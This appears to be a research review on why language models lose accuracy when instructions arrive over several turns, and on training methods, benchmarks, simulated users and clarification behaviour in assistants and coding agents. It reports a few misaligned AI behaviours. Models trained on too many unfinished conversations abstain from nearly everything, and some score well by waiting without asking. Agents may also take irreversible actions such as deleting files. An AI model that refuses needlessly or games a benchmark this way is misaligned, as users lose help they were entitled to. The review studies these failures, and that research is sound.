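$$\mathcal{L}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,m_i)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_i\,\|\,m_i)\Big],\qquad m_i=\tfrac12(p_i+q_i).$$

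The loss measures how far the two sets of probabilities lie from their midpoint, averaged over the answer. In the snowball problem, for example, the answer states how many snowballs Jay gains per hour. If the teacher gives 90% to "12" and 10% to "20" at that point, while the student, misled by an earlier reply that ignored the melting, gives them 30% and 70%, that token adds about 0.21 to the sum. It would add nothing if the two agreed, and 0.69, the maximum, if they disagreed completely. The student's earlier replies stay in its context, but the loss doesn't apply to them.

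### How much of the gap closes?

The researchers trained five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on 103 maths problems, with ten conversations per problem. "One message" in the table refers to the CONCAT condition, which lists the shards together.

| Model | One message, before | Sharded, before | Sharded, after | Recovery rate | One message, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
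| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100% | 52.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 76% | 82.6 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 82% | 77.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 75% | 88.0 |

The recovery rate is the share of the original gap that training closes. For Qwen2.5 7B it is

$$R=\frac{78.7-58.9}{85.0-58.9}=\frac{19.8}{26.1}\approx 76\%.$$

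The paper's abstract gives a more favorable figure, with the trained models reaching 92% to 100% of the scores they get when all the instructions arrive in one message. Qwen already reached 69% by that measure before training.

The smallest model recovered fully, but its score on complete one-message problems fell by 7.6 points, perhaps because a model of this size has little spare capacity for new behaviour. The other four models' scores on these problems changed by at most 4.4 points.

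Some of the improvement comes from models answering once they have all the information. In 22% of conversations, the original Llama 3.1 8B never attempted an answer, even after the user had supplied everything. Training cut this to 3%, and the other models also improved. Answering too early was therefore only part of the problem.

The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 8B after each part of the training. Fine-tuning alone raised its sharded score from 44.7 to 55.6. Adding self-distillation raised it to 60.0 when the replies in the earlier turns were ready-made, and to 71.7 when the student wrote those replies itself. Practice at recovering from its own conversations thus helped about as much as learning to hold back. Ordinary distillation from a larger teacher was not a substitute, since Llama 3.2 3B's score fell from 39.2 to 30.7 when Llama 3.1 8B taught it this way.

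### Database queries and tool calls

The maths-trained models also improved on database queries and tool calls after further fine-tuning, with no more self-distillation. Each model trained on 96 to 201 examples of database queries or 45 to 67 of tool calls. Llama 3.1 8B's sharded score rose from 31.4 to 62.0 on database queries and from 45.0 to 84.9 on tool calls, close to its one-message scores of 65.4 and 89.6.

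It is hard to tell how much of this is transfer from maths. Phi-4's score on tool calls rose from 29.9 to 89.0, far above its original one-message score of 67.3, because the extra examples taught it to follow the checker's strict format, which it had often broken. A fairer test would give the same examples to models without the maths training.

### Rewards for holding back

*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* uses reinforcement learning instead. In some training conversations, the user gives every piece of the instructions, and the model receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In others, the user stops before giving them all, and the model receives 1 if its last reply contains the word "Abstain". The researchers argue that without the second reward, a model would learn to attempt an answer at every turn, because only a correct answer could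 be rewarded.

A model that starts training on long conversations rarely answers correctly, so it gets little reward to learn from. Training therefore begins with complete problems in one message, and the average reward at this stage serves as the baseline. It then moves to problems split into two shards and adds another shard whenever the average reward reaches 80% of the baseline, up to five shards.

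When instructions arrived in pieces, Qwen3 8B kept an average of 62.6% of its one-message score across four tasks before training and 75.1% after. The trained model also recognised 73.4% of incomplete problems as not yet solvable, up from 33.5%.

Training needs the right mix of finished and unfinished conversations. The next table shows how results for the smaller Qwen3 1.7B changed as the share of unfinished conversations grew.

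| Unfinished conversations in training | Share of one-message score kept | Unfinished problems recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| None | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

Abstaining is easier to learn than solving problems, so with too many unfinished conversations the model abstains from nearly everything.

In *ICPO*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) reward any reply other than an attempted answer when a maths problem lacks a condition. This raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy in multi-turn conversations from 35.4% to 55.4%. The paper's results show an average gain of 75% over the untrained models and about 22% over ordinary reinforcement learning, although the paper describes the 75% as the gain over ordinary reinforcement learning.

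### Recovering from a wrong start

Abstention doesn't help if the first message looks complete but contains a mistake. Suppose the user says that Jay makes 30 snowballs an hour and later corrects this to 20. The model had no reason to wait, and now has to drop its first calculation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, who identified contextual inertia, designed their training for this case as well as for sharded conversations.

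They keep only conversations in which the model does worse than it would with all the correct information in one message. The model then writes several final replies to each, and a reply *y* of *n* tokens earns

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + \alpha\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_0(y_i\mid \text{full information},\,y_{<i})\right)^{1/n}.$$

The first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The second, the single-turn anchor, measures how likely the original model π₀ would have been to write the same reply if given the full information. For a reply of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the anchor is the cube root of their product, 0.36, or about 0.71. The weight α is small enough that a correct reply still scores higher than a wrong one.

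In sharded maths conversations, Qwen2.5 7B's score rose from 63.8% to 85.7% with the anchor. Training on the same kind of conversations with a reward for correctness alone reached 80.3%, so most of the gain didn't need the anchor. When users corrected earlier mistakes, the version without the anchor did slightly better, at 83.6% compared with 82.2%. DPO used correct one-message answers as preferred replies and the model's own errors in conversation as rejected replies. It didn't improve the sharded score, and the score after corrections fell from 66.9% to 52.2%.

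Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, use self-distillation without first teaching the model to hold back. In their canonical-context distillation, the student writes the final answer after a sharded conversation. A frozen copy of the original model, which has the complete problem in one message, then supplies its own probabilities for each token of that answer. With *h* for the conversation, *c* for the complete problem and *y* for the student's answer, the loss is

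$$\mathcal{L}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h,y_{<i})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid c,y_{<i})\big).$$

This penalises the student model most for assigning probability to continuations that are unlikely under the teacher model, such as a number left over from an earlier guess.

Qwen3 8B's score on sharded maths problems rose from 65.9 to 82.5, while its score on complete problems stayed at 90.2. Its average on five other kinds of task rose from 36.9 to 49.8 with no extra examples, which is cleaner evidence of transfer than the results for *Found in Conversation*. But the method improved maths scores much less for other models. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 46.5 to 53.5, and Qwen3 4B's from 55.2 to 56.9.

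Training also taught Qwen3 8B to disregard a wrong answer already in the conversation. In a separate test, the researchers placed a wrong earlier solution next to a complete maths problem. The original model's score fell from 90.2 to 33.0, while the trained version scored 89.3.

In both kinds of self-distillation, the teacher has the same information as the student, which seems to matter. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) trained agents with a teacher that had extra information, such as reference solutions, and some of the agents performed worse than before training. The student copied the teacher's steps without the information that justified them.

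*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also trains the model on the middle turns. For these turns, the teacher is given only the user's messages so far, without the assistant's earlier replies. Qwen2.5 7B's average sharded score on four tasks rose from 52.8 to 66.1, compared with 57.6 for single-turn anchors under the same training budget. When *MAIGO* was run without training on the middle turns, the score reached 61.6.

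### Resetting the conversation instead

Similar gains may be possible without changing the model. When Zheng, Zhu and colleagues deleted the untrained model's earlier replies before it gave its final answer, its score on tool calls rose from 16.8 to 54.5, higher than the 46.8 it reached after training. In maths, it scored 78.0 with deletion, compared with 82.5 after training.

Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, reset a conversation only when the model seems confused. Their system works as follows:

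1. It measures the model's uncertainty as the entropy of its next-token probabilities, averaged over each reply.
2. If the average rises by more than a set threshold from one reply to the next, the model rewrites all the user's messages so far as a single request.
3. A fresh copy of the model answers that request, and the conversation continues from there.

With these resets, GPT-4o averaged 75.6 on five tasks, compared with 51.4 in ordinary sharded conversations and 66.3 when the user repeated everything at the end. The resets can hardly explain all of the 24-point gain over ordinary sharded conversations. GPT-4o triggered one about every 51 shards, and each problem had about six, so only about one conversation in eight or nine had a reset. Even if every reset had turned a failure into a success, the score would have risen by about 12 points. The researchers took the 51.4 from Laban and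 Hayashi's results instead of running their own baseline, so other differences between the experiments may account for the rest.

A comparison on Llama 3.1 8B gives better evidence that the timing of resets helps. On tool calls, resets triggered by entropy raised the score by 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for resets at fixed intervals and 4.5 for random resets, even though the system made fewer resets when entropy triggered them.

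Each reset needs two extra runs of the model and discards any useful work in the assistant's replies. *MT-OSC* (2026) instead condenses the history in the background, removing up to 72% of its tokens in ten-turn conversations. *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to condense the history into a short set of notes, which it rewrites at every turn.

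Prompting alone is less dependable. *Found in Conversation* tested a prompt that told models not to answer until they had every value. When instructions arrived in pieces, the prompt raised the scores of the two largest models by about 7 points but lowered those of the other three by 5 to 13.

### Does the cure reveal the cause?

The teacher in self-distillation is the original model, so the gains show that these models could already solve many of the problems they failed in conversation. The gains don't show why the models failed, because all the experiments started with finished assistants, and the same training could help no matter which earlier training stage caused the failures.

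A result from Wang, Mu and colleagues counts against a simple version of the critics' argument. Ordinary reinforcement learning on one-shot maths problems made models answer more directly when information was missing, yet Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy in multi-turn conversations rose from 35.4% to 47.2%. The model had also become better at maths, which may have hidden some harm from answering too early.

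Single-turn anchors and canonical-context distillation both score only the model's next reply to a conversation that has already taken place, yet they recover much of the performance lost when instructions arrive in pieces. Judging one reply at a time can therefore improve multi-turn performance if the training includes conversations that have gone wrong and the judgements are accurate. Neither method uses human preferences, though, so these results don't rule out that raters contribute to the problem by rewarding confident guesses.

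### Waiting without asking

The simulated user in the sharded test supplies the missing details whether or not the model asks for them, so a model can score well just by waiting. *Found in Conversation* checks this directly. Llama 3.1 8B reached a final score of 71.7 when it learned from GPT-4o-mini's holding replies, which asked for specific missing details, and 70.1 when it learned from its own. The difference is within the margin of error, so asking a specific question adds little to the score on this test.

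Other methods require even less of the model. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, by Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters went from solving 1.8% of incomplete maths problems to solving 61.6%. The model only had to write "insufficient information" for the program to supply the sentence that the researchers had removed.

CollabLLM shows the reverse pattern. Its training encourages it to ask questions, but when Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested it on maths problems given in pieces, it scored 43.3%, about the same as the original Llama's 44.3%. Their own method raised the same Llama model to 65.4%. They acknowledge that their method assumes a user who volunteers every necessary condition. If Jay's friend never mentions that the snowballs melt, a model that has learned only to wait will still answer "three hours".

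## Do the measured gains hold up with real users?

Most of the gains from new training methods were measured in tests with simulated users. These gains carry over to real users only if the tests measure the right abilities and the simulated users behave enough like real ones.

### What a competent assistant would do

To handle a conversation well, an assistant needs to ask questions when they are worth the user's time, ask about what matters, use the reply, stop asking once the request is clear, and recover from mistakes. Common measures capture only some of these abilities, and an assistant can often score well without them.

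| Measure | What it tests | How it can rise without competence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ambiguous requests that lead to a question | Part of knowing when to ask | Asking about every request |
| Ratings of the questions themselves | Asking about what matters | Questions that sound thoughtful but don't change the answer |
| Judged engagement, or number of turns | None of the abilities directly | Asking more and answering later |
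| Final score in a sharded conversation | Using new information and recovering | Waiting for a user who volunteers everything |
| User satisfaction | All of the abilities, indirectly | Making the user feel understood |

*Curiosity by Design* (2025), a study of a coding assistant trained to ask questions, used ratings of this kind. Computing students compared sets of questions about 100 vague programming requests written by GPT-4o-mini. They rated only the questions, so their ratings can't show whether answering them would have led to better programs.

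### What a conversation earns and costs

A success rate gives a correct answer the same credit after one question as after five. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, present a benchmark, RegretBench, that also counts what the conversation costs. Each test has an ambiguous request and a hidden list of things the user might mean. The assistant can ask up to five questions in its own words, a program works out which detail each question is about, and GPT-5 Nano writes the user's replies. The conversation then scores

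$$R = U - C - P.$$

*U* is 1 if the assistant settles on the intended meaning and 0 otherwise. *C* rises with the amount of text the assistant writes. *P* is the sum of penalties, such as those for asking a question that can't separate the possible meanings or asking one when the meaning is already clear.

Regret is the difference between this score and that of a reference planner, a program that chooses questions using the benchmark's own list of meanings. Normalised regret divides it by the most that clarification could have gained:

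$$\text{normalised regret}=\frac{R_{\text{planner}}-R}{R_{\text{planner}}-R_{\text{immediate}}}$$

Here *R*_immediate is the score of the best immediate answer. A value of 0 means the assistant did as well as the planner, 1 means it did no better than answering immediately, and a value above 1 means it did worse than answering immediately.

Suppose a user asks where the City-County Building is, and four cities have one. The question comes from the paper, but the numbers below are invented for illustration.

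| Behaviour | *U* | *C* | *P* | Score | Regret | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner: asks which city, then answers | 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers for one city at once | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Asks which city, then answers | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Also asks two needless questions | 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Does the same in much longer messages | 1 | 1.20 | 0.20 | −0.40 | 1.38 | 1.86 |

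The last three assistants always find the right building, but the last one scores worse than an assistant that guesses and is wrong three times out of four.

Something similar happened with real models. On factual questions, GPT-4.1 identified the right meaning 79.3% of the time, asked 1.2 questions on average and scored 0.66. Llama 4 Scout was right about as often (79.5%) but asked 2.1 questions and scored 0.44. K2-Think V2, a reasoning model, was right 74.5% of the time, asked 4.1 questions and scored −4.24.

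Asking too many questions explains only part of K2-Think V2's score. It asked over three times as many questions as GPT-4.1, but the penalty for its text was 40 times as large. If each of its messages had received the same penalty as GPT-4.1's, it would have scored about zero. The benchmark therefore penalises wordiness heavily, and its penalty per token isn't based on any measurement of what people find tiresome.

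In a product-search version, where the assistant had to find the item a shopper wanted, none of the three models tested did clearly better than answering at once (normalised regrets of 0.99, 1.07 and 2.01). When the simulated user sometimes contradicted itself, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 2.3 questions instead of 1.1, and its score on factual questions fell from 0.57 to 0.40.

RegretBench is a better test than a success rate of how well an assistant asks clarifying questions and judges when to stop. But each conversation ends when the assistant answers, so the benchmark can't test whether the assistant recovers from a wrong answer. Ta and colleagues have not yet checked the simulated conversations against real ones.

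### How simulated users differ from people

Two studies replaced the simulated user in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, with real people. The user receives a task, such as returning an order, and the agent carries it out by looking up and changing records in a database. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 airline and retail tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 of the retail tasks, with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared people and simulators in maths tutoring and document writing.

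| Users' messages | People | Simulated users | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Questions to the agent | 9.8% | 18.8% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Words per message, maths tutoring | 15.5 | 89.5 | Dou and colleagues |

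The table shows Zhou and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o as the simulated user. They describe a typical person as first asking for help with a return "under Sarah", while a simulator starts by giving the full name, email address, order number and date. When something goes wrong, people may complain that it is ridiculous, whereas simulators politely try something else. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%.

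Telling a simulator to act more like a person doesn't reliably fix this. Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of how closely simulators resemble people into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7, and the best simulator scored 76.0. A prompt based on the study's findings made some of GPT-5-mini's habits more human, but on a sample of tasks it lowered the model's overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

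Seshadri and colleagues found that tests with simulated users both understated and overstated an agent's success with real people. They grouped tasks by how often GPT-4o, as the agent, succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. On tasks where it had never succeeded, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Chance may explain part of the first difference, because an agent that solves a task one time in five will fail all five runs about a third of the time. Chance can't easily explain the second difference, though each group contained only three tasks.

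The choice of simulator also changed the results. On the full set of retail tasks, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated user raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. This 8.9-point increase is larger than several of the training gains described earlier.

Simulators also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated results were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

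These errors could teach an assistant to ask too many questions. In the earlier example, asking is no longer worthwhile if short or careless replies cut the success rate after a question from 95% to 80%. A simulator that always gives full replies does not reproduce this drop. One that never objects to a wrong answer, like the user in the sharded test, makes guessing look worse than it is. A simulator that corrects every mistake would have the opposite effect.

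The people in these studies also followed written tasks and had no orders of their own to return, so they may have been more patient or more careless than real customers.

### Simulators trained on real messages

Part of the problem is that most simulators are assistants told to play a user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained Llama 3 8B to predict what users wrote in 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. It predicted each message from the conversation so far and a GPT-4o summary of what the user wanted. The resulting model, UserLM-8b, also learned when to end the conversation.

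UserLM-8b kept to the role of user much better than GPT-4o did. In one test, each model played a user who had asked a quiz question, and the assistant said it didn't know the answer. GPT-4o then offered an answer itself in 61% of cases, compared with 6% for UserLM-8b.

Naous and colleagues tested GPT-4o as the assistant on 65 maths and Python tasks with different simulated users. It scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They consider the lower figure the more realistic estimate, but no human users did the same tasks for comparison. UserLM-8b also revealed only about 76% of the necessary information, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and often added requirements that weren't in the original task, such as a particular function name. The simulator may therefore have caused some of the assistant's extra failures.

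UserLM-8b did poorly in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, scoring 62.0 on their index against GPT-4o's 71.2. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. τ-bench requires the user to follow detailed instructions, which UserLM-8b's training on brief summaries didn't prepare it for. Simulators trained on real messages can still be better for training assistants. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, people preferred an assistant trained with such a simulator, but not one trained with a simulator that only role-played.

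A simulator used for training also has to react sensibly as the assistant's behaviour changes. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, tested this with 4,146 shopping conversations involving 897 people. About a fifth of the conversations were with a deliberately bad assistant, which misread keywords and dwelt on trivia. People reported more than twice as much frustration with it as with the good one. All three simulators differed noticeably from people, but the two that used human conversations, either as examples or for fine-tuning, adapted more realistically to unfamiliar assistant behaviour than the one that used only a prompt.

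### Can an unrealistic simulator still rank assistants?

Developers may only need a simulator to rank assistants in the same order as real users would. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants, then had simulated users repeat the tasks. With a basic prompt, the rank correlation between ratings from simulated conversations and people's ratings was 0.61 for maths tutoring and 0.55 for document writing. Giving the simulator a profile of each person's habits, such as how briefly they wrote and how they gave feedback, raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. The simulations cost less than 3% as much as the human study.

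This is the best evidence for simulated users, but the profiles came from the same conversations that the simulators were trying to reproduce. A developer with a new product would first have to collect conversations with people. In document writing, people also rated all but two weak assistants about equally, so a simulator could do fairly well just by ranking those two last. And a rank correlation only measures whether the order is right, so a reported gain of ten points might not be ten points with people.

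Simulators are less reliable when they rate the conversation. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by 55% of the scale's range. A similar bias could affect CollabLLM, whose training reward includes a language model's rating of interactivity.

### How people receive clarifying questions

People generally welcome good clarifying questions. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment on everyday decisions, participants rated the questions 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17% agreed that answering them took extra effort. Participants who answered questions rated their satisfaction with the assistant 5.3 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.9 among those who didn't. They also asked for changes to suit their preferences less often, after 11% of the assistant's answers compared with 19%.

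People were more satisfied but no better at telling good answers from bad. When the assistant asked questions, acceptance of correct answers rose from 61% to 76%, and acceptance of faulty ones rose about as much, as described earlier.

Participants were less careful about topics the assistant had asked about. For example, the assistant might ask whether a user wants to install a smart lock themselves, then recommend one they can install but that will arrive after their deadline. Participants accepted 60% of answers with an error on a topic they had been asked about, compared with 43% when the error was on another topic. They named the error in 23% of the first set of cases and 37% of the second. The answer had followed their stated preference, so they may have assumed that part needed no further checking.

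Participants didn't always correct the mistakes they noticed either. They accepted 24% of the faulty passages where they later said they had noticed the error, and 90% of those where they had only suspected one. Simulated users that correct every mistake they can detect are therefore unrealistic too.

The study can't show when questions drive people away, because participants were paid to finish. Each task also had only two questions, which researchers had screened for quality, and each question came with two ready-made options.

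Older research on web search has similar gaps. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) used records from Bing, which sometimes showed a clarifying question with clickable answers. Dissatisfaction was 16.6% lower in sessions where people used this feature than for Bing overall. According to the paper, the comparison isn't fully representative, since people chose whether to click and may have had different kinds of searches. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) found that longer questions and questions about a particular aspect of the search tended to be more useful. But it defined a useful question as one that leads to higher satisfaction, so its findings don't show whether people found better information.

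Users' judgements of success can also differ sharply from automatic scores. Of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures in Zhou and colleagues' study, people considered 70.6% successful. Of those it marked as successes, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. The benchmark requires one exact final state of the database, so a result that the customer would accept can still fail. But customers can't see the database and may miss a wrong entry, so a test of interactive competence needs both measures.

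### Evidence from field experiments

The strongest evidence would come from randomly assigning real users to different assistants and measuring what they achieve. *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (Jarboui and Memari, 2025) reports one such experiment at Gorgias, whose shopping assistant handles about 200,000 messages a day for online stores.

Their system decides whether to ask by searching the store's catalogue. It scores the 50 best matches for relevance and turns the scores into shares that add up to one. It then divides the entropy of these shares by its maximum, log 50, to get a number *B* between 0 and 1. The assistant recommends a product if one stands out (*B* close to 0) and asks a question if many match about equally well (*B* close to 1). The same request can therefore be vague in one store and specific in another, as "nails" would be in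 a nail shop with hundreds of products and a beauty shop with only a few nail products.

In the live test, shoppers had longer conversations with this system than with the earlier one, in which a language model decided when to ask without access to the full catalogue. Jarboui and Memari had chosen the number of exchanges as their measure of success, but a longer conversation could mean either that shoppers were more interested or that they needed more messages to get the same help. The share of conversations that led to a purchase rose slightly, but the change wasn't statistically significant. The paper doesn't give the size of that change or the number of shoppers, so the test may have been too small to detect a useful gain. The test also changed only the rule for when to ask, not the training of the model.

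No developer seems to have published a field experiment comparing a general-purpose assistant trained on whole conversations with one trained on single replies. Such an experiment would have to measure more than how long people stay, because users often leave without saying whether they got what they needed or gave up. Researchers would need to check the outcome of the task, such as whether the code ran or the customer returned the product.

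## How often do current assistants and coding agents stop to ask?

Developers publish rules for how their models should handle unclear requests, and Anthropic has measured how often its coding agent stops to ask. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as editing files, running code or sending messages, as well as write replies.

### What developers want their models to do

In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI told its models to respond to an unclear request with "a robust answer or a safe guess" if they could, stating assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. It also told them to avoid trivial questions and to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person wants. Liu, Zhu and colleagues blame much the same assumption for failures in sharded conversations.

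OpenAI's rules for agents were more cautious. An agent unsure of the user's goals was supposed to avoid irreversible losses. Before a long job, it was supposed to agree with the user on what it could do and spend, and when it had to stop for approval. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model lists the dates, the hotel area, a budget of $4,000 and its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, then asks once for corrections to any of them. OpenAI also warned that asking users to confirm every trivial step could train them to approve everything automatically.

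OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. By his account, a model facing an ambiguous request should now cover all the readings if possible, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. He also notes that users can now override the section on limiting side effects, such as deleted files, which previously bound everyone.

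The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, a public statement of how Claude should behave, tells Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It also says that waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so Claude should look for ways to keep working in the meantime.

These are aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the new version, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

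### What changes when the assistant can act

If an agent is 70% sure what the user wants and a wrong guess would waste three hours of work, guessing wastes 54 minutes on average. Asking saves time if the user replies within 54 minutes, but not if the user is asleep. The agent can lose less time by doing another part of the job while it waits.

Irreversible actions are different, because repeating the work doesn't undo them. Waiting eight hours for an answer may be worthwhile if it keeps the agent from deleting the wrong files. In the threshold for asking derived earlier, working as an agent can increase both the burden of a question and the harm from a mistake.

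Agents also can't ask all their questions at the start, while the user is still there. In *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki and colleagues removed details from database tasks and counted how many of the missing details Claude Opus 4.6 asked about. It asked about 61% when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description. One task was to count "quick" pit stops in motor races, without a definition of "quick". An agent may not realise it needs to ask for a cut-off until it has looked for one in the data.

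### Questions from Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. A blog post by the software company Cosmic, *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), reports that on the most complex tasks Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

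The table shows the most common reasons why it stopped.

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only about one in eight stops was to clarify a vague request. The most common reason for stopping was to let the user choose between approaches, which can matter just as much if the user cares about the difference.

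The study doesn't show whether these were the right questions. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before it changes anything, may affect the figures. Claude also classified the sessions. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Claude could probably have prevented some of those interruptions by asking, and others by looking more carefully. The 32% doesn't include users who didn't notice a wrong assumption.

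Agents make most small decisions without asking the user. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, people made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The agent took about ten actions per prompt. The study excludes non-interactive use, which is a substantial share of activity. In those sessions, there may be nobody to answer a question.

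### Software tasks with missing details

For *HiL-Bench*, annotators took 300 software and database tasks and built three to five gaps into each. Of the gaps, 42% were missing details, 36% were ambiguities and 22% were contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names southern ones. The agent could question a simulated colleague, a language model that answered if the question was about one of the gaps and otherwise replied "irrelevant question".

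Elfeki and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking. The table shows how often each agent solved a task in at least one of three attempts, first with all the details and then with some missing but the option to ask. The last two columns show the share of missing details the agent asked about and the share of its questions that were about a missing detail.

| Task and model | Solved, all details | Solved, may ask | Gaps asked about | Relevant questions |
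|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Software, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
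| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

All four agents missed most of the gaps in the software tasks. Their success rates understate how often they asked about gaps, because an agent had to fill every gap to solve a task. An agent with a 60% chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four only 13% of the time.

The share of relevant questions may also be too harsh a measure. The simulated colleague could answer only questions about the planted gaps, so a sensible question about which of two designs the user preferred would count as irrelevant. Claude Code often stops to ask real users questions like that.

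The paper concludes that poor judgement about asking is a flaw in the models, not specific to the task. Claude's results suggest that the task matters too. On a measure that combines the last two columns, it ranked first of the four models on database tasks and last on software tasks.

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) separates three skills in software tasks: detecting that details are missing, asking about them, and using the answers. According to the blog post *The Silent Guessing Problem* (2026), the paper's main finding is that agents almost never ask for clarification when instructions are ambiguous. Claude Code asks more often in real use, but this is consistent with the finding because its users are present and the model has a dedicated tool for asking them questions.

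### Can a different set-up make the same model ask?

In *Ask or Assume*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) used one agent to detect missing information and another to write code. This system solved 69.4% of underspecified software tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the difference came from the set-up. The two-agent system asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones, which Edwards and Schuster describe as well calibrated.

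An agent that asks more on harder tasks can still miss necessary questions. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that this often happens with methods that let the model decide whether to ask, including Edwards and Schuster's. ClarifyGPT, an older method, writes several versions of a program and asks about where their behaviour differs, but many of its questions are unnecessary. *CONTRA*'s own method also looks for questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour, then filters out the unnecessary ones. When allowed up to five questions, it struck the best balance between missed and unnecessary questions with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5.

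Other work examines what agents should ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses 700 underspecified software tasks to estimate how much each kind of missing information affects success, and also studies which questions users can answer. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), an agent questions a simulated client before it builds a program from scratch. *SWE-Clar* scores the agent's understanding of the requirements separately from the software, to distinguish failures to ask from failures to write code.

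### Obstacles that agents don't report

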